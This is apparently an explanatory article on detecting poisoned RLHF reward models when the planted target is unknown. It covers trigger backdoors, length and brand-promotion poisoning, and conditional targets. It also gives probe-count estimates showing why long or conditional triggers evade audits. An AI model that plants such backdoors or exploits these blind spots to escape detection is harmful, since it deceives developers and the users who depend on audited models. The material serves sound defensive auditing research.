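# Auditing reward models for poisoning when the target is unknown

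## Reward models, poisoned preferences and what the auditor does not know

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models helpful and safe. People compare responses, and the reward model learns to predict their comparisons. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons are expensive to collect, so many developers hire large pools of annotators or start from public datasets. Anyone who can slip altered comparisons into that data, which researchers call poisoning, can change which responses the reward model scores highly.

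Checking a reward model for poisoning is fairly easy when the auditor suspects a specific target. To test whether the model favours Coca Cola, for example, the auditor can compare its scores for replies with and without the name. The task is harder when the auditor suspects poisoning but does not know the target. The difficulty then depends on what an attacker can plant and how much of the model and its data the auditor can see.

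### From comparisons to a score

The training data consists of preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with two responses, of which an annotator has marked one, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. The reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that $y^+$ wins:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

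Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

This loss does not depend on whether a label is honest. A false label can even have more influence than a true one, because the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the score gap is proportional to $1-P$, which is largest where the model's current prediction disagrees most with the label.

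The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the result, so an auditor learns very little from a single score. A useful probe (a test input scored to check one candidate target) therefore usually compares two responses to the same prompt.

The scores reach the language model by one of several routes. In Best-of-N training, the language model writes N responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the top-scoring one, and the language model trains on the picks, often for several rounds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead looks for a policy $\pi$, meaning the language model viewed as a distribution over responses, that maximises

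$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the language model before this stage, and the second term penalises drift from it. The exact solution is $\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A planted bonus of $b$ points therefore multiplies the odds of a favoured response against an unfavoured one by $e^{b/\beta}$, but a response that $\pi_0$ almost never writes can still be rare. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs. The reward is then implicit in the language model's probabilities.

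### What an attacker can plant

An attacker can flip the labels on existing preference pairs or add new pairs. So far, the attacker's chosen target has mainly been a trigger in the prompt, a general behaviour, or an entity in the response.

The standard example of a trigger comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They appended the word "SUDO" to some harmful prompts in a public dataset and marked the more harmful response as the better one. Their aim was a reward model that inverts its ranking when the trigger is there. If $y^+$ is the harmless response, $y^-$ the harmful one and $t$ the trigger, the condition is

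$$r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x+t,\,y^+)<r(x+t,\,y^-)$$

A poisoned reward model is meant to rank responses normally unless the trigger is present, and then to reverse the ranking. Real poisoned models reverse it on only some pairs. When the attacker supplied 0.5% of the preference data, the share of triggered test pairs where the model ranked the harmless response higher fell from 75% to 44%, and 4% poison lowered it to about 30%. An auditor therefore has to look for a change in this rate, because testing a single pair can miss even a working trigger. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned. Six other strings worked about as well as triggers, including a single dollar sign, so the auditor cannot assume the trigger is long or unusual.

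Poisoning can instil a general behaviour that needs no trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out to make a language model write longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, while the reward model's accuracy at telling safe from harmful responses fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. To an auditor without the clean model for comparison, 50.2% would look like indifference to length. Wang and colleagues also tied the behaviour to a trigger, questions beginning with "How". The poisoned language model wrote a longer answer than the clean one for 70% of those prompts, against 54% of other prompts.

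### An entity in the response: Best-of-Venom

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, planted a preference for replies that mention a chosen name in a chosen tone. They tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six entities (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), two sentiments (positive and negative) and two public datasets. The datasets were Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which has 349,000 training pairs from Reddit votes, and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has 44,000.

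The attackers used a language model, PaLM 2, to rewrite good replies so that they mentioned the entity. They then added three kinds of preference pairs: a planted reply preferred to a poor ordinary reply, a planted reply preferred to one that mentioned the entity in the opposite tone, and a poor ordinary reply preferred to an opposite-tone one. They added 3,500 pairs to SHP (1% of the data) and 2,000 to HH-RLHF (4.6%). The reward model had 3 billion parameters.

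The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each reward model scored the first-named reply higher, averaged over entities and sentiments. "Preferred" and "rejected" are the replies that the dataset labels as better and worse.

| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over rejected | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Planted over rejected | 57.7 | 91.4 | 79.9 | 94.7 |
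| Planted over preferred | 22.2 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 89.8 |
| Planted over opposite tone | 49.7 | 91.9 | 49.3 | 91.7 |
| Rejected over opposite tone | 42.3 | 61.1 | 20.1 | 53.9 |
| Preferred over opposite tone | 77.8 | 78.7 | 35.3 | 70.9 |

The ordinary held-out test in the top row gives no sign of the attack, but the third row does. There, the poisoned models chose the planted reply over the dataset's preferred reply nearly nine times in ten, even though no training pair had set a planted reply against a preferred one. The rate for individual attacks ranged from 71.4% (Coca Cola, negative) to 97.0% (Coca Cola, positive), both on HH-RLHF.

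On SHP, a clean reward model already chose the planted reply over the preferred one in 64.7% of pairs, so a 65% preference for replies that mention Shell would not be evidence of poisoning by itself. Length confounds the HH-RLHF result a little, because inserting the entity made replies longer, and a rule that always picks the longer reply would choose the planted one 76.8% of the time. But the clean model chose it in only 22.2% of cases, so length cannot be the main explanation. Replacing the name with a similar one weakened the preference without removing it, so the name itself also mattered.

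The added pairs determine how much of the target is the entity's name and how much is the tone. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left out the opposite-tone pairs, the HH-RLHF models favoured the entity in any tone, picking the ordinary preferred reply over an opposite-tone mention in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who probed only with praise would have seen much the same result from models trained with or without those pairs, and might have described the target wrongly.

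After three rounds of Best-of-N training, 18 of the 24 attacks had carried over to the language model. For positive mentions on HH-RLHF, at least 99.5% of replies contained the entity in the intended tone, whatever the prompt. In one of the failed attacks, on SHP, the reward model poisoned in favour of Coca Cola chose the planted reply 94.0% of the time, but only 6.1% of the language model's final replies praised the drink. This is probably partly because the starting model rarely mentioned it, although praise for refugees was just as rare at the start on HH-RLHF and ended near 100%. The Coca Cola language model could easily pass an audit while its reward model remained poisoned and could be used to train another language model.

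### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 add

Later work has mostly moved away from fixed strings and names. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes flipping labels on a single topic, after which the reward model misjudges responses on that topic. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) targeted safety, using features inside a reward model to choose which labels to flip. Flipping 0.5% of them lowered a small model's safety score on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, from 92.3 to 83.1, and flipping 5% lowered it to 71.8. The chat score stayed at around 90. Flipping 5% of labels at random did not lower the safety score (92.8), so the damage depends more on which labels are flipped than on how many. An auditor can detect this attack with a standard benchmark if the benchmark covers the category and the auditor knows what score to expect.

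The attack in *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model give harmful answers when a request is violent and its author sounds angry. With 10% of the data poisoned, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by DPO gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests paired with angry phrases it had never seen in training, compared with 51.2% for a model poisoned with the fixed string SUDO. The attack also outperformed the fixed string under PPO, where a separate reward model supplies the scores. To recover such a target, an auditor would have to identify a region of possible prompts rather than a single string. That region may also be wider than the attacker intended, since *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 22 language models, found that the effect of poison can spread to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

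Other papers cover more kinds of models and attacks. *BadJudge* (2025) studies language models that grade other models' outputs, which are closely related to reward models. A one-token trigger in 1% of the grader's training data tripled the attacker's score. The paper considers attackers who poison web text, act as dishonest annotators, or tamper with the weights. Tampering with the weights would leave no trace in the original training data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) extends preference poisoning to image generators. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of how many false preferences an attacker needs to enforce a chosen policy, both with a reward model and with DPO.

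A DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of pairs to make models speak ill of AI whenever the subject arose. The attack succeeded in 30% of test cases for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. The paper's analysis suggests that here too, the models' learned preference transferred only partially to what they wrote.

### What the auditor may hold

An auditor without a suspicion lacks the trigger, the entity and the behaviour. Each kind of access narrows these down differently.

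| The auditor holds | Trigger | Entity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; measured rates have no baseline |
| Weights | Unknown; open to search by gradient once the auditor assumes an effect | The same | The auditor has to assume one |
| Training data | Probably among the strings, topics and styles in the data | Probably among the names in the data | Unknown wherever honest annotators might disagree |
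| A clean comparison model | Unknown | Unknown until a probe mentions it | Visible, unless a trigger hides it |

With scores only, each probe tests one guess, and the number of possible guesses is very large.

An auditor with the weights can use gradients and internal activations, which do carry traces of poison. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a test on one of the poisoned reward models from Rando and Tramèr, in which a small classifier was trained to separate pairs whose ranking the trigger had reversed from ordinary pairs. On raw activations from the HH data, its accuracy was 54.3%, close to chance. Accuracy rose to 92.7% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. (On a dataset of factual questions, raw activations already gave 88.7%.) But the classifier learned from examples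 that contained the trigger, so the result is good evidence that the trace exists and much weaker evidence that someone who does not know the trigger could find it.

Poisoned samples can be hard to recognise even with access to the training data, which seems the most useful thing to give an auditor because a planted name or string usually has to appear in it somewhere. The planted replies in *Best-of-Venom* closely resembled the originals, and a flipped label adds no new text at all. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, point out that preferences are subjective, so there is no gold standard for checking a label. To measure how much prior knowledge helps, Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a mixture of 450 clean and 50 poisoned samples, with three levels of briefing: general knowledge of such attacks, the nature of the emotional triggers,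 and the telltale ways those triggers appeared in the text. Detections rose and false alarms fell with each step, though the best-briefed auditor had in effect been told most of the answer.

The best baseline is a matched control, a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. The 50.2% figure for longer answers looks harmless on its own, but it is almost nine points higher than the control's. A control helps much less with a hidden trigger, because the two models can agree on nearly every probe that doesn't contain the trigger. Another developer's reward model is a poor substitute for a matched control, since it will differ for many reasons unrelated to poisoning.

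In practice, an auditor may have neither the training data nor a clean reference model for comparison. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned language models, assumes that both are missing. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, or the model may have been released openly without its training data. One of the benchmark's planted behaviours is hostile text about a particular entity. The entity's presence in the context triggers it, so there is no separate trigger token to find.

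## How many probes an audit would need

An auditor with only a reward model's scores has to guess each target, even one as arbitrary as "Quartz ledger:", the language-model trigger used as an example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). The total number of response pairs needed is the number of candidate targets times the number of pairs needed to test each one. Testing one candidate usually takes between 4 and a few hundred pairs, while the number of candidates can run from 1 to more than $10^{25}$, so the number of candidates affects the total far more than the number of pairs per candidate.

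### Counting the candidates

Reward models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ strings of $k$ tokens. For $V = 128{,}000$, about the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, there are $1.3\times10^5$ strings of one token, $1.6\times10^{10}$ of two and $3.4\times10^{25}$ of five.

The one-token search is practical. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to a few short questions. There were about 128,000 responses for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma. They thought the same search over longer responses would take too much computation.

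Entities, topics and styles have no fixed vocabulary, so the auditor has to draw up the lists. Christian and colleagues also scored a ready-made list of about 7,500 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, but an attacker could easily choose a company or politician who isn't on it. For illustration, the table assumes one million entities, two tones, 1,000 topics and 100 styles.

| Target | Formula | Candidates |
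|---|---|---|
| One-token trigger | $V$ | $1.3\times10^5$ |
| Two-token trigger | $V^2$ | $1.6\times10^{10}$ |
| Five-token trigger | $V^5$ | $3.4\times10^{25}$ |
| Entity in a given tone | $2E$ | $2\times10^6$ |
| The same, in one topic only | $2ET$ | $2\times10^9$ |
| The same, in one topic and one style | $2ETS$ | $2\times10^{11}$ |
| Entity and tone in one topic, with a one-token trigger | $2ETV$ | $2.6\times10^{14}$ |

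Each condition added to the target multiplies the number of probes by the number of candidates for that condition. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that an attacker might add a condition that restricts mentions of the entity to certain prompts, to keep them from appearing in nearly every reply. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, includes several behaviours that are conditional. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

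An "or" has the opposite effect, because it gives the auditor more ways to hit the target. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) has the formula for a list of $N$ items of which $w$ are live. If the auditor tests a random $B$ of them, the chance of missing every live item is

$$\binom{N-w}{B}\bigg/\binom{N}{B} \;\approx\; (1-B/N)^w$$

Testing a tenth of a long list has a 90% chance of missing a single live item, but only a 35% chance of missing all of ten. The same paper proves that an auditor who knows only the yes-or-no result for each item must test all $N$ before correctly declaring the list clean, since any untested item could be the target.

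### One million entities in two tones

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a reward model favours replies that mention any of a million entities positively or negatively. That makes two million candidates. For each candidate, the auditor takes $n$ prompts, obtains a reply to each that mentions the entity in the chosen tone, and counts how often the reward model scores that reply above an ordinary good one.

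A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean candidates would produce 100,000 false alarms here. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. Each candidate then gets an error rate of $0.05/2{,}000{,}000 = 2.5\times10^{-8}$, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit is at most 5%. To pass this stricter test, a candidate's win rate has to be 5.45 standard errors above the clean rate. If the auditor also wants 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of flagging a target that really is there, the normal approximation gives

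$$n=\left(\frac{5.45\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the clean win rate and $p_1$ the poisoned one. The *Best-of-Venom* rates for planted over preferred replies supply realistic values. On HH-RLHF they were 22.2% and 87.8%, so

$$n=\left(\frac{5.45\times0.416+1.645\times0.327}{0.656}\right)^2\approx 18.3$$

which rounds up to 19 pairs. On SHP the rates were 64.7% and 89.8%, and the much smaller gap raises the requirement to 153 pairs. For two million candidates, the totals are 38 million and 306 million pairs. The normal approximation is crude for samples this small. An exact binomial calculation gives about 25 and 140 pairs instead, for totals of 50 million and 280 million.

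This much scoring is feasible. Best-of-N training in the *Best-of-Venom* experiments needed about 4 million reward scores (32 responses to each of roughly 40,000 prompts, three times over). The auditor can score the ordinary replies once and reuse those scores for every candidate, so 38 million pairs require about 38 million scores, roughly ten times as many. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters and inputs of 200 tokens, one modern data-centre GPU might compute 250 scores a second, which would take about two days at the HH-RLHF figure and two weeks at the SHP figure. Generating millions of natural replies with a language model would probably take more computation than scoring them.

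The auditor can also save work by dropping weak candidates early. Suppose the auditor tests each candidate on five pairs and keeps it only if it wins at least three. At the HH-RLHF rates, a poisoned candidate passes 98.5% of the time and a clean one 7.6%. Testing each remaining candidate on 25 fresh pairs brings the total to about 14 million pairs and keeps overall power above 95%.

Such savings have a limit. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) considers an auditor who knows that at most one of $M$ candidates is live and can choose each probe based on earlier results. Let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the clean to the poisoned distribution of results, which measures how much one probe of the live candidate reveals. After $n$ probes, the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least $1-\sqrt{nD/2M}$, so reducing their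 sum to one third takes at least $8M/9D$ probes. The *Best-of-Venom* rates give $D = 1.14$ for HH-RLHF and $0.23$ for SHP. With two million candidates, any search strategy therefore needs at least 1.6 million pairs for HH-RLHF and 7.9 million for SHP.

That bound assumes each probe tests only one candidate. Shihab and colleagues also prove that when one exact query can expose up to $b$ candidates, the minimum number of queries falls by a factor of $b$. A reply that names ten companies might test ten candidates at once, if a planted preference for one of them still raises the reply's score.

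### Clean rates differ between entities

The calculation so far uses the same clean rate for every candidate, but clean rates vary. Across the six entities and two tones in *Best-of-Venom*, they had a standard deviation of 10.4 points on HH-RLHF and 6.9 on SHP. Part of the HH-RLHF spread comes from tone, since the clean model chose positive mentions in 30.5% of pairs and negative ones in 13.9%. An auditor can account for that by using a separate baseline for each tone. If a candidate's clean rate is one standard deviation above the average, the required sample rises from 19 to 32 pairs on HH-RLHF and from 153 to 264 on SHP. Using these larger samples for every candidate on the list would take 64 million pairs on HH-RLHF or 528 million on SHP.

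Unknown clean rates are a harder problem. With 153 pairs on SHP, the test flags any candidate that wins at least about 86% of them. If clean rates followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 6.9 points (a rough guess from so few entities), about 2,300 of the two million candidates would have a true clean rate above that threshold. The Bonferroni correction wouldn't remove them, because it protects only against chance and these would be real preferences that nobody planted. Adding pairs makes the problem worse, because the test then flags smaller differences from the average rate. A matched control solves most of the problem by giving each candidate its own clean rate.

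Real models have unplanted preferences of this kind. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 language models about 42 brand categories. In 26 of them, the brand the models recommended most often was not the one they named most often. For running shoes, they named Nike but recommended Brooks. In three open training pipelines, DPO moved the choice towards the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, although the preference data contained almost no brands. A search of 260,000 pairs from one pipeline for requests in those categories found only three where the chosen answer led with the recommended brand. These were language models, but the result makes it unlikely that a million entities would share one clean rate in a reward model.

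### Longer strings and extra conditions

A search for one-token triggers takes little compute, but the compute needed grows rapidly with trigger length. If a trigger lowers the harmless response's win rate from 75% to 44%, as Rando and Tramèr's did at 0.5% poison, testing all 128,000 one-token triggers takes 91 pairs each, or about 12 million pairs. Testing the $1.6\times10^{10}$ two-token triggers takes 150 pairs each, or 2.5 trillion. Each pair needs two new scores because the candidate string changes the prompt for both responses. At 250 scores a second per GPU, the two-token search would take about 600 GPU-years, which a large developer could conceivably pay for but an ordinary auditor could not. For five-token triggers, a million GPUs would need more than four billion years to score each string once.

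Extra conditions on an entity raise the cost in the same way. The next table uses the *Best-of-Venom* rates and the normal approximation.

| Candidates | Pairs each, HH-RLHF | Total | Pairs each, SHP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a specific suspicion) | 4 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 million (entity and tone) | 19 | 38 million | 153 | 306 million |
| 2 billion (entity, tone and topic) | 25 | 50 billion | 211 | 420 billion |

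The number of pairs per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the multiple-testing correction adds little. Nearly all of the increase comes from having more candidates to test. With 1,000 topics, scoring alone takes between 6 and 54 GPU-years, and a language model has to write at least 50 billion replies. Adding a one-token trigger as a further condition raises the scoring time to more than a million GPU-years.

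The auditor can't avoid this by ignoring topics and testing each entity on random prompts. If the preference appears in only one of 1,000 equally common topics, the HH-RLHF win rate over all prompts rises from 22.2% to 22.27%. Detecting that difference takes about 20 million pairs per candidate, compared with 25,000 for testing the topics one by one. Random prompts also rarely reach the right topic. It takes about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-thousand condition at least once, by the calculation in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026).

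An auditor can feasibly test a plain list of entities, but can't feasibly search for long strings or for targets with several conditions without already knowing something about the target.

### What partial knowledge removes from the count

Knowing one part of a target divides the number of candidates by the number of options for that part. For example, a preference for one entity, in one tone and one topic, behind a one-token trigger, has $2.6\times10^{14}$ candidates. Knowing the entity divides this by a million, knowing the trigger by 128,000, knowing the topic by 1,000 and knowing the tone by only 2. An auditor who can obtain just one fact should usually ask who would benefit, because the list of entities is the longest. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that none of five prompting techniques detected anything in their language models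 until the auditors knew who the model favoured. With that fact alone, no technique had a detection rate above 17%.

An auditor who knows the whole trigger doesn't need to search for it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a check that scores one preference pair with and without the trigger to see whether the ranking reverses. One pair can miss a working trigger, but at Rando and Tramèr's rates, 25 pairs are enough to test a single suspected trigger, compared with 12 million to search the whole vocabulary.

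Knowing even the kind of target to look for saves many probes, because a search of the wrong list finds nothing however many probes it uses. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a scanner for trigger strings was tested on two language models that had such triggers, and it ranked the true trigger first in both. The same scanner flagged none of 18 models whose poison affected a whole task without a trigger string. Automated auditors have a similar weakness. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reports that Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another, under-reports planted preferences when it uses its 111 default instructions, which target misaligned behaviour. Looking for preferences required new instructions and a new scoring method.

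*ToxScreen* searched for triggers when the behaviour and the trigger's position were already known. It tried about 24,000 tokens in 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million probes per model, and made sure that the planted trigger was among the tokens. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. An auditor of a reward model would need separate response pairs for every suspected behaviour, so testing for four behaviours would roughly quadruple the number of probes. The trigger's position may matter less, because the models tested in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) responded to a trigger in much the same way wherever it was in the prompt. Other words also set off the behaviour in those models.

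Imprecise triggers like these can greatly shorten the search. *TokenScanner* (2026), which examines add-on weights for image generators, found that most fragments of a multi-token trigger set off the planted behaviour on their own. If the same holds for a five-token trigger in a reward model, the auditor can look for one token at a time, with about $5V = 640{,}000$ tests instead of $V^5$. But an attacker could probably prevent this by adding training examples in which a fragment appears without the planted behaviour. The opposite-tone pairs in *Best-of-Venom* similarly narrowed the target.

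A probe can also work without naming the exact target entity. In *ToxScreen*, a model with a trigger based on names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. When Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each planted name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, the poisoned HH-RLHF models still chose the reply with the substituted name over the preferred reply in 63.8% of pairs on average. An auditor could therefore sort a million entities into, say, 10,000 categories and test one member of each. At that average rate, the screen would take 42 pairs per candidate and about 840,000 in total. It would miss some targets, though, because some substitutes work less well. Replacing Antifa with FARC in negative replies, for example, gave a rate of only 37.2%. On SHP, the average for similar names was 75.4%, only about 11 points above the clean rate for the original names,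 and ordinary differences between entities could easily hide a gap of that size.

A comparison model can help choose the candidates. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks tokens by the differences between two models' logits, a language model's raw scores for possible next tokens. The paper applies this to a language model that researchers trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The tokens near the top included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", each of which pointed to one of those beliefs. A reward model has no next-token scores, but an auditor with a matched control could rank entities by how far the two models' scores differ.

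With the training data, an auditor could shorten the list of entities further by keeping only names that appear often. In the HH-RLHF attack, all 2,000 added pairs mentioned the planted entity. If the full 46,000 pairs mention ten names each on average, at most 460 names can appear in 1,000 pairs or more. Testing them all in both tones takes about 10,000 pairs instead of 38 million. If an attacker succeeded with fewer poisoned pairs, the auditor would have to include rarer names, and the list would grow.

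## Listing candidate targets and testing each one

The counts so far were for a given list of candidates, but in practice the auditor has to write the list, choose a probe for each item, and use the scores to rank the candidates so that a planted target comes near the top. Christian and colleagues did much of this when they scored whole vocabularies with public reward models, none of which was known to be poisoned. *Localize-and-Detect* describes a search that did find planted content, but in language models. Applying either method to a poisoned reward model therefore requires some extrapolation.

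### Where the candidates come from

| Source | Best suited to | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model's vocabulary | One-token triggers and names | Longer names and phrases, topics, styles |
| A database of entities | Companies, people, causes | New or obscure names, nicknames, anything that isn't an entity |
| A collection of tasks or topics | Preferences confined to one kind of request | Tasks that nobody collected, narrower conditions within a task |
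| Hypotheses written by a language model | General behaviours and styles | Arbitrary strings, anything absent from the replies it works from |

The vocabulary is the only complete list of candidate targets, but it covers only single tokens and leaves out many everyday words. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) took 162 nouns about achievement and relationships from a psychologists' word list, and only 82 were single tokens in both the Llama and Gemma vocabularies. The list also leaves out names like Planned Parenthood, which take more than one token.

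A database can hold longer names. The Wikipedia items that Christian and colleagues scored average 2.1 words each. These items came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two they rank higher. Visitors also upload the items, so the list covers whatever they happened to find interesting.

A language model can suggest candidates that nobody would put on a fixed list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one propose possible biases in plain English and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours replies with redundant spacing or made-up content. They also report evidence that repeated rounds work better than taking the best of many one-off guesses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a related method, which starts from 50 scored pairs of replies and keeps a model-written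 explanation only if edits to the replies confirm it.

These methods can explain only differences that appear in the replies they start from. Fifty pairs of replies would probably be enough to reveal a planted preference for long answers, but almost certainly not a planted preference for one minor politician, because none of the replies would mention the politician.

### Scoring every one-token answer

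Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model there. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", attached every token in the vocabulary as an answer, and sorted the tokens by score. The tokens included emoji, bits of code and word fragments in many languages. The researchers then repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

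The rankings differed a lot between models. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "sonder" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model ranked "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Both models gave very low scores to the names of some minority groups, perhaps because those names appear mostly in the rejected replies of safety datasets.

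A high rank on these lists is weak evidence of poisoning on its own, because some odd items rank high with no sign that anyone planted the preference. One is "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. On the entity list, which has 7,530 items, five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

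Some of the variation is predictable, and an auditor can allow for it:

- **Word frequency.** Common words tended to score higher. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for the "best" question, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". A candidate name is therefore best compared with names that are about as common.
- **The question.** Most models distinguished more finely among positive words when the question was positive. A good answer to "best" was usually a bad answer to "worst", but a few tokens scored well on both. A planted favourite might do the same, although so did "sonder" and harmless evasions such as "depends".
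- **The base model.** Reward models start out as language models and keep some of their leanings. With 54 wordings of the question, Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models ranked words like "success" higher, and Gemma-based ones words like "friends". The gap appeared even when the researchers trained both kinds on identical data, and it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to narrow it substantially. A comparison model should therefore have the same base as the audited one.

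Reward models rank the entities differently from one another, and even more differently from people, so neither provides a close baseline. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. On the entity list, it averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's visitors.

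The 2026 study also planted a preference and recovered it, though in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer the positive questions with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". For each token they then compared its probability before fine-tuning, $p$, with its probability afterwards, $q$. The plain log ratio $\log q-\log p$ gave large values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

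$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

On questions held out from training, this put all ten planted words in the top ten, as long as the test used the same chat format as training. This was an easy case because the fine-tuned model answered every held-out question with one of the ten words. For a reward model, score differences from a matched control could be used in the same way.

The exhaustive search covered only single-token answers because the number of possible strings grows too fast with length. Reward models are also slower to search than language models, because they need a separate pass for every answer, while a language model gives probabilities for every possible next token in one pass. The 2026 study therefore used a short list of nouns instead of the full vocabulary for most of its 54 questions.

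For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an existing method for finding text that makes language models ignore their safety training. GCG starts from a string such as "x x x" and improves it one token at a time, using the gradient to pick promising swaps. The researchers changed its objective to search for very high or very low rewards. On the small Gemma model, it soon found short strings such as "\*\* LOVE \*\*" that scored about 9, twice the 4.6 of the best single token.

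GCG needs the model's weights, and it can miss the highest-scoring string. On the question "What is the best thing ever?", searches from two starting strings led to quite different answers, which scored 9.7 and 9.3. The one-token search can't miss the best token, because it tries every token.

Testing one-word answers may also miss some targets. *Best-of-Venom* poisoned its reward models with whole replies that praised or criticised an entity. Poisoning of that kind might have little effect on the score a model gives the single word "Shell" as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

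### Writing a fair pair for each candidate

For most entities and behaviours, a better probe is a pair of full replies that differ only in the candidate. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses similar pairs to test a reward model that had acquired a bias towards the word "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote two replies to each of 1,000 prompts that the reward model had not seen in training. The two replies had similar content, but only one contained "AI". The reply with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the average score was 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. Four outside reward models more often gave the higher score to the reply without the word, so the replies with "AI" were probably not just better written.

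Keeping everything else equal is difficult. One planted reply in *Best-of-Venom* gives advice on avoiding wrinkles and then adds that Coca Cola has been preventing serious thirst for over 130 years. If a reward model scores this reply below the original, it could be reacting to the brand or to the irrelevant sentence. Irrelevant sentences like this one may partly explain why the clean HH-RLHF model chose planted replies over preferred ones in only 22.2% of pairs.

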